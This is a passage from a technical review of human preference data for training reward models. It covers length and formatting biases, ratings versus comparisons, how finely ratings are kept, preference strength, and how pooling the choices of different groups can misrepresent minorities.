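General rules can also make a dataset look more harmless than it is. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices people had made in Chatbot Arena. They grouped the replies into 21 categories, which covered more than 89% of the distinct reasons. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. When 50 people guessed why others had made a choice, they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they were judging which reason sounded plausible, and "clarity" could describe a very wide range of answers.

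### Length and formatting

Labellers often choose the longer answer, so Movva and colleagues hold length constant. In the analysis by Findeis and colleagues, the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 62% and 72%, though it applied to far fewer pairs.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a trait is associated with an answer being chosen, weighted by how often the two answers differ on it. On this scale, from −1 to 1, structured formatting scored 0.17 in Chatbot Arena, verbosity 0.16 and refusing −0.05. The small effect for refusing is compatible with the 31-point penalty, because refusals appear in only 16% of pairs, so the penalty averages out to about 5 points across all pairs. A developer who looks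 only at the most widespread traits could miss a rarer one that matters more for safety.

The same work compares groups of judges on the MultiPref dataset. The score for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of experts, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Hiring experts instead of non-experts would therefore reduce the preference for long answers but not remove it, and using GPT-4-Turbo would not reduce it.

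Not everyone shares these tastes. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's labellers prefer paragraphs to lists, although the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists. A single reward model would still favour lists for that minority. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the exceptions, using Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer over one at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting.

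Length bias is hard to correct because a longer answer may contain more useful detail and therefore be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites work in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

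Recent reward models still have these problems. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise scores. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and the same correct answer padded from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

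Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, and the accuracy of the five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that didn't express doubt.

### Correlates, not causes

None of these summaries proves why people chose as they did. Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with choices and may not have caused them, and Findeis and colleagues say the same of their rules. For example, answers that use headings may also be better organised or come from stronger models. In Chatbot Arena, as in PRISM, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that this can confound reward modelling, because people's aims influence both what they ask and what they choose. Someone who requests erotic fiction probably wants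 to read it, so their vote is weak evidence of what other users would choose between the same two answers.

A language model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. Fein and colleagues' tests show that expressing doubt affects how reward models judge an answer, because the answers they compared were otherwise identical. To show that a feature affects people's choices, researchers would need to ask people to choose between answers that differ only in that feature.

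Another approach is to ask the person who made the choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, observe that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably didn't do so because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model can't rule that out. Their method prompts a language model for plausible reasons, condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions and links each one to a direction in the embedding. After every choice, some participants see what the program has inferred about them and can correct it.

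The researchers tested the method with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Compared with using the same number of random directions, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting participants reject wrong inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. Participants in the film study still preferred the profiles that included their corrections, so people's preference for a profile doesn't prove that it predicts their choices better.

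With 15 dimensions, the method accounted for only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The researchers have not yet tested corrections with people who judge chatbot answers.

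## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers teach the same thing?

Most preference datasets consist of comparisons, partly because of early experiments with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. Each judgement typically took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, given in less than an hour. The researchers used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging how a robot moved.

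The researchers also tested whether the format affected learning, using a program instead of people to provide perfect labels. The program either marked which of two clips had earned more reward or gave the exact reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be easier for a model to learn from, but the test didn't measure whether people compare more reliably than they rate, since a program supplied all the labels.

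Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, list several well-known weaknesses of rating scales: people use the same scale differently, the context affects their scores, and the best items all get the top score, so the ratings can't separate them. Most of the studies they cite favour comparisons. But a person has to keep two items in mind to compare them, which is harder with long texts than with two-second clips. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, but comparisons can be far better at ordering the top items once those have been identified.

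### How one opinion can produce two labels

Ratings and comparisons may simply be two ways of measuring the same opinion. Fageot and colleagues build this assumption into their model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. In a simplified version for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the Bradley-Terry formula keeps its form, and a threshold t replaces the second answer's score:

P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − t)))

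Suppose the threshold is 0 and two answers have scores of 2 and 1. The better answer gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time and the other 73% of the time. If people judge the answers independently, the two ratings will match in 68% of cases, favour the better answer in 24% and favour the worse one in 9%. People comparing the answers directly would pick the better one 73% of the time. The ratings and the comparison would favour opposite answers in about 13% of cases, even though both measure the same score. Disagreement between formats is evidence of different opinions only if it exceeds what ties and random variation would produce.

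If ratings and comparisons measure the same score, a developer can combine them. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that using both could work better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those items.

### Rating and comparing Alpaca's answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The prompts ranged from everyday questions to writing tasks with detailed rules. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 1,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call the two answers equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their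 own judgement.

Four workers labelled each item, and the researchers combined the labels of three of them. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie. The result differed from the direct comparison for 59.4% of the pairs. GPT-3.5, which labelled a much larger set in both formats, disagreed with itself on 58%. (The main text of the paper swaps these two figures, but the tables make clear which is which.)

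In these percentages, a tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a disagreement. The full results show these cases separately from those where the two formats favour different answers.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Same winner in both | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
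| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In about three-quarters of the cases where human ratings and comparisons disagreed, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Many of the ties in the ratings probably occurred because scores were crowded near the top of the scale, since around 80% of the answers scored above 4 and people often gave a 7. The two formats gave opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs. That is about a third of the pairs where neither format gave a tie, compared with the half expected by chance.

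People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the combined view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the format altered the label about as often as changing the worker did.

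That doesn't rule out an effect of format. The 63.1% figure compares two sets of labels that each combine three workers' judgments. Combined judgments should be steadier than one worker's, so changing only the workers might have produced higher agreement. Giving half credit for ties also raises the scores. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and winners would score about 56% under this rule, so both figures indicate very noisy data.

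In another test, the researchers had people rate two answers side by side and compared these ratings with those of answers shown alone. Both sets used the same 1-to-7 scale, but after conversion into preferences they also disagreed for 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can see both answers. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the difference.

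GPT-3.5's labels are better evidence that format matters. The same model gave both the ratings and the comparisons, with random sampling turned off, so differences between workers can't explain the 58% disagreement. But some of its ties came from the procedure, because the researchers asked for each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and recorded a tie if the choice changed. With GPT-4 as the judge, the disagreement fell to 50%.

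### What people look for in each format

The researchers asked some workers to explain their judgements. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither answer included a blank. Workers who rated each answer on its own checked it against the rules. They gave the first answer a 4 and the second, which broke more rules, a 2. But two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the second. One of them liked that it was a riddle and found the first boring.

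In this example, a rating measured how well an answer met the request, while the comparison drew attention to the differences between the two answers. One example doesn't establish a general pattern. Here the raters penalised the dense answer and the workers who compared the answers preferred it, but the paper's abstract describes people rating dense answers higher and favouring accuracy in comparisons.

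Ratings and comparisons were more likely to give opposite winners when the two answers were rated closely. The answers' human ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the formats disagreed, compared with 1.58 when they agreed. The choice of format is therefore likely to matter more for a developer who collects labels mainly on answers of similar quality.

### Does each format favour its own model?

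Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model to predict ratings and another to predict comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, they generated 64 answers with Alpaca-7B and used each reward model to pick the best one. Judges compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to measure how often the chosen answers won.

When people judged by comparison, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the ratings model raised this to 39.2%, and using the comparisons model raised it to 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparisons model. The researchers concluded that a model does better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training labels.

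The human results support only half of this conclusion. The comparisons model had a clear lead when people compared answers. But the ratings model led by only 0.7 points when people rated them, and with 553 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the two models were effectively level by that measure.

The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. In a version of the experiment with a different type of reward model, the ratings model won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and the comparisons model won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. But all the labels that trained the reward models also came from GPT-3.5. Each reward model may have learned how GPT-3.5 judges in one format, and then scored well when GPT-3.5 judged in that format again. There were too few human labels for training, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn from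 people's ratings or comparisons.

The original reward models used a different loss for each format, but that difference did not explain the result. When the researchers converted GPT-3.5's ratings to comparisons and used the Bradley-Terry loss for both, each model still did better in its own format. However, the conversion discarded 57.4% of the pairs because they were ties.

### When the same people use both formats

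A year later, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported a better-matched test from the chip company NVIDIA. The same people both rated and compared the answers. Each labeller saw a prompt and two answers, rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose the better one. They could call it slightly better, better or much better, or reject both answers, but could not call the two equal. Most pairs went to three to five labellers.

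The difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the overall preference, at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation would probably have been lower if people had rated and compared on separate occasions, because these labellers saw both answers while rating and chose between them right afterwards. The researchers also removed outlying labels and the pairs with the widest disagreement, which probably raised the correlation too.

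Comparisons still captured preferences that ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons derived from ratings, which UltraFeedback and other datasets rely on, are therefore a poor substitute for direct ones. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got comparatively weak results when they trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these derived comparisons.

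They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on ratings and comparisons of the same answers to the same prompts, then tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5. Adding how strongly labellers preferred an answer raised the comparison model's score to 92.7, nearly closing the gap. Of the trained models, the best scored 93.7 and was trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons with preference strength.

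Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information labellers gave. A gap of 0.3 points is too small to show which is better. Plain comparisons scored higher than ratings on mathematics and coding (97.9 to 95.8), while ratings scored higher on safety questions (94.6 to 90.5). But the dataset excludes unsafe prompts and answers, so the safety scores show how well training on ordinary requests carried over to safety questions, not which format is better for collecting judgements about harm.

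### Robots again, with six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten control environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The original case for comparisons rests on tasks of this kind. The six types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, values for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

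Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, and the two based on groups of situations generally did best. On the robot tasks in 2017, comparisons had a general advantage. One possible reason for the difference is that Metz and colleagues created the ratings by sorting rewards into ten levels, which removed the wide variation in size that had made exact rewards hard for a model to predict.

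The researchers also added random errors to the labels. In the environments where they examined this most closely, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on group values. This is weak evidence about how people would perform, because the group values came from averaging the true reward, which people can't observe. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect in practice. Random errors also differ from those of a person whose standards drift during the day or who prefers whichever answer comes second.

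In a study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of similar control tasks and generally didn't seem to find it difficult, which is some evidence against the idea that rating is too hard to be practical. But they often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. Some of this variation may be the inconsistency that worried Christiano and colleagues, and some may reflect qualities that people cared about but the programmed reward left out.

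### How much detail should a rating keep?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about harmful text. Their experiments show the effects of simplifying ratings before training, though the team didn't collect comparisons.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts with answers and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile, including a question about why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone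 who believed in patriarchy.

They used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO, with the less toxic of two answers as the chosen one. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters and little or no safety training left. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score fell compared with the same models before DPO.

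| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on five points | 0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | 0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, merged into two points | 0.198 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

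The five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point ones. Their advantage over three-point ratings is less certain, because the paper calls it marginal but reports almost the same p-value as for the comparison with two-point ratings.

All participants used the five-point scale. The researchers made the shorter scales afterwards by merging categories, so the experiment measures how much is lost by discarding detail that people have already given. Someone offered only two options might think about the question differently, or might be willing to judge more answers in the same time.

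Merging categories probably also reduced the number of training pairs. If one answer is rated "strongly disagree" for toxicity and another "disagree", DPO can learn to prefer the first. On the three-point scale both become "disagree", so DPO has no difference to learn from. The two-point version also loses the neutral ratings. Ali and colleagues don't report how many pairs each version contained, so the five-point scale may have done better because it supplied more examples, more informative ones, or both.

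### Keeping or removing disagreement

The same problem affects the results on disagreement. On average, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed for 85% of answers. Keeping only unanimous ratings would therefore leave roughly 260 of the 1,761 answers, and those are probably the most obvious cases. A sixfold drop in the effect is unsurprising when most of the data has been removed.

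Averaging people's ratings did much better than taking the most common rating or picking one person's rating. All three methods leave one label for each answer, so the number of answers can't explain everything. An average uses everyone's rating, but with about three people and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That makes a majority vote much like picking one person's rating, which fits the similar results of 0.158 and 0.146 for those two methods.

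Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement is a useful signal that developers should preserve, and emphasise that keeping all the ratings worked 53% better than majority vote. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, even though it, like majority vote, removes the record of who disagreed. The results are stronger evidence for using every rating than for keeping each person's view separate.

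Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach to disputed labels. They dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and another 22% whose average preference was close to zero, because they considered such labels likely to be noise. Their reward model still did very well. However, the two teams removed very different amounts of data, and NVIDIA's labellers mostly judged how helpful answers were. Disagreement about helpfulness may come more often from a missed error, while disagreement about toxicity may reflect a lasting difference in values. Neither study tested this explanation.

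GPT-4o-mini's scores are another reason for caution. Two human experts checked only 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average, but the result depends on differences of a few hundredths. A model could also lower its toxicity score by becoming evasive, and the researchers' measures of emotional awareness and general knowledge might not reveal that.

### Whose ratings trained the model

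Groups of participants rated the same answers differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each demographic group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The gender effect is nearly as large as the 0.044 difference between the five-point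 and two-point scales.

A difference in overall strictness between the groups would not produce these effects alone. DPO learns from which of two answers is rated higher, so if one group rated every answer a point lower, the order of the answers would stay the same and so would the trained model. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or combining several people's ratings must have created differences between the datasets.

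GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal or White participants, so the higher scores don't mean that these participants were better judges of it. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could seem more emotionally aware to Black users and still get a lower score. The participants did not judge the trained models, so the study doesn't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

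## What can a choice between two answers not express?

A choice between two answers does not record preference strength, which is how much better one answer is than the other. Someone who rates an answer 1 out of 5 records a stronger objection than someone who rates it 3, but in a comparison both would pick the other answer and produce the same label. When a developer pools many people's comparisons, the reward model also does not represent who disagreed or how much each of them had at stake.

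### Same labels, different priorities

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They would label every comparison identically, so a training method would receive the same data from each and return the same model. One of them would get the wrong model, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

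Training does make trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher on 27% of them, although the overall loss fell. In their main example, one model corrects a medical error, worth 100, and another improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 overall.

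RLHF trains a model to raise its average score over all prompts, so multiplying every score on the medical prompt by 100 could change which model has the highest average. A single choice shows only which answer is better, not how large that multiplier should be.

### Can Bradley-Terry scores recover strength?

A Bradley-Terry reward model infers the gaps between scores from how often people choose one kind of answer over another, and in principle those gaps could measure how strongly people prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person compared the same answers many times, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the frequencies would reveal how much that person valued each answer, up to a constant. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem treats the result of each comparison as fixed, so it doesn't rule out measuring strength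 of preference this way.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that inferring the strength of a preference from choice frequencies works in practice. Most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, so a reward model has to estimate the frequencies from similar pairs. The frequencies also depend on how easy a difference is to see. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would assign both pairs the same gap. *MixDPO* (2026) describes a related weakness in existing methods, which typically use one fixed sensitivity for all examples and so treat every label as equally decisive. A better noise model could let the sensitivity vary, but it would need evidence beyond the choices to distinguish an obvious difference from an important one.

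Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the preference strengths people report don't follow the logistic curve that the formula implies. This evidence is weaker, because the formula describes random variation in choices between the same two answers and is compatible with many different spreads of values across pairs.

The gaps also depend on how the developer selected the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which a judge picks the best of N sampled answers and the developer pairs it with a rejected one. In the simplest version, the judge never makes a mistake and the rejected answer is a separate random sample. The learned scores then put the answers in the right order. But when there are many possible answers, the gap between two of them is approximately

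gap = (N − 1) × log(percentile of the better answer / percentile of the worse answer)

For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.59 when N is 2, 1.76 when N is 4 and 4.11 when N is 8. The implied chance of choosing the better answer therefore rises from 64% when N is 2 to 98% when N is 8, although the judge's opinion of the two answers hasn't changed. The formula also uses only the answers' percentiles, so it doesn't account for how much better one answer is.

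### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a 5 on a rating scale isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. In their version of DPO, training adjusts the language model until the difference between two answers' implied scores matches the stated amount. They prove that a reward model trained on such amounts leads to the best available model if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of answers.

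Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. Some judgements measured value against a reference improvement, set at 1, instead of in money. The labellers reported that each judgement took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. On a small set that several people labelled, their judgements matched about 67% of the time.

The first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge the models as a whole. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset and ran the other tests in the table. The Arena-Hard benchmark measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

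| Test | DPO with choices | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred answer in held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

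As the theory predicts, training on amounts barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model did better on the pairs that labellers cared about and worse on style. A developer who shares the labellers' priorities would accept that trade-off.

The evidence for a better chatbot is weak, though. Both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time, and the 55% improvement in win rate was a rise from 3.8% to 5.9%. On held-out pairs, both models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the version trained on amounts ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the penalty strength β, a far larger difference than the half point between the methods in the main test.

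The first test is more convincing statistically. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In 44 of those, the method that used amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much, compared with 16 for ordinary DPO. But the same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts. They may have reached those verdicts by roughly adding up the amounts they had just written down, which would favour the method that used amounts.

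The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. Exaggerating every amount equally wouldn't matter, because the researchers rescaled each labeller's amounts. But if labellers exaggerated more about medical advice than about poems, the model would learn the wrong priorities.

### Grading the choice

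A cheaper approach is to ask for a grade along with each choice. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's labellers rated the chosen answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the helpfulness choices graded "significantly better" and 54.7% of those graded "negligibly better / unsure". For the safety model, the figures on safety choices were 94.3% and 55.3%. Strong preferences therefore tend to be more predictable, so ordinary Bradley-Terry scores probably contain some information about strength even when labellers give no grades.

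Meta used the grades by subtracting a margin from the score difference before calculating the loss. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3 it is 2.13, so training pushes the two scores much further apart. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade. Other developers have converted grades to probabilities, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest, and all three methods require somebody to choose the numbers.

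The extra information has not become a standard part of training. Meta removed the margin after finding that its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert's textbook says the most common practice is to reduce each graded label to a chosen and a rejected answer.

Afsharrad and colleagues train a reward model to learn the cut-offs between grades along with the scores. If the cut-offs are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives a 27% chance that a labeller will call the higher-scoring answer significantly better, a 35% chance of better and a 20% chance of slightly better. The remaining 18% covers a tie or a preference for the other answer. On held-out data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, the method predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%.

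The researchers tested the best version of their method with three starting models, two datasets and two benchmarks. It had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations, so learning the cut-offs usually helps but doesn't always beat picking the numbers by hand. In one comparison, it made 282 errors while a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433, and the average score gap in those errors was 0.50 instead of 3.83. Some of the reduction in the gap may be a change of scale, because the training method penalises large cut-offs and so probably keeps all the scores smaller.

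Grades help with Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, but they would fail if there were more style improvements. If "significantly better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, the medical correction outweighs the two style improvements by 3 to 2. Four style improvements would outweigh the correction by 4 to 3, even though the correction's original value is 100 and theirs would total 0.8.

Developers can also infer how strong a preference is without asking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as how long a labeller took, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are quicker than others and some texts take longer to read, so the method ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one labeller. In simulations, it matched the performance of a standard Bradley-Terry model with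 61% to 83% of the data. The response times in those simulations were artificial, and the language-model experiments used agreement between labellers instead.

Even a good measure of preference strength may not show whether one person has more at stake than another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's own standard deviation, so everyone's preferences count as equally strong overall. That is harmless if all the labellers are estimating one developer's priorities, but not if they are expressing their own interests.

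### When a minority has more to lose

Suppose that, compared with the alternative, an answer gives 60% of people 1 more unit of value and 40% of people 10 fewer. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, this answer wins 60% of comparisons, although the average change in value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4. If the minority lost only 1 unit, the average would be +0.2, but the labels would be the same.

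A Bradley-Terry model would score the majority's answer 0.41 above the alternative in both cases. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, training would ideally produce a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, even though none of the labels is a mistake.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't given to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users would benefit slightly, but some low-income students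 wouldn't learn how they could afford university. The hidden context here is the user's income, but it can also be the question the labeller was answering or a random lapse of attention.

The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the alternatives. The following example, with three answers and two groups of people, shows how the result can differ from both the average value and the majority's choice.

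| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model would give B the highest score, because everyone prefers B to C. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored highest. The scores depend on which other answers people saw, even when nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

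Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many it has. A Bradley-Terry model generally gets the order right when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every answer, as ordinary random error does. It can fail when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, as with the Pell Grant. A model trained to predict numerical values would converge on the average in both cases, which is an argument for ratings if people can give them on a common scale.

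However, the average isn't always the right goal. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count gives less weight to extreme values. But under Borda count, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Scoring disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range widens when people's choices about an answer conflict for reasons that don't appear in the text. A developer can examine answers with wide ranges or score them cautiously, using a value near the bottom of the range.

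Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons, without giving the reward model the question each labeller had answered. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harm data alone and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% when it scored answers cautiously, using the first percentile of each range, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the cautious scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the standard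 model. The researchers tested only reward models, so the results don't show how a chatbot trained with these scores would behave.

The method still learns from comparisons, so the impossibility result also applies to it. A wide range can show that people disagree about the Pell Grant, but it can't reliably show how much each group would gain or lose.

### How much value can pooling lose?

Random errors can make pooled choices more informative. In the earlier example, suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking what is best for them. Those who gain 1 choose the answer 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never do. The answer wins 44% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores it below the alternative. But if the minority is 20% instead of 40%, the answer wins 58% of comparisons even though its average value is −1.2. This happens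 because once someone almost always rejects an answer, making it even worse for them hardly changes their choices.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much value this can cost. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people choose with Bradley-Terry errors. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

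(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

where s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. In other words, even the best method could deliver less than half of the achievable value in the worst case.

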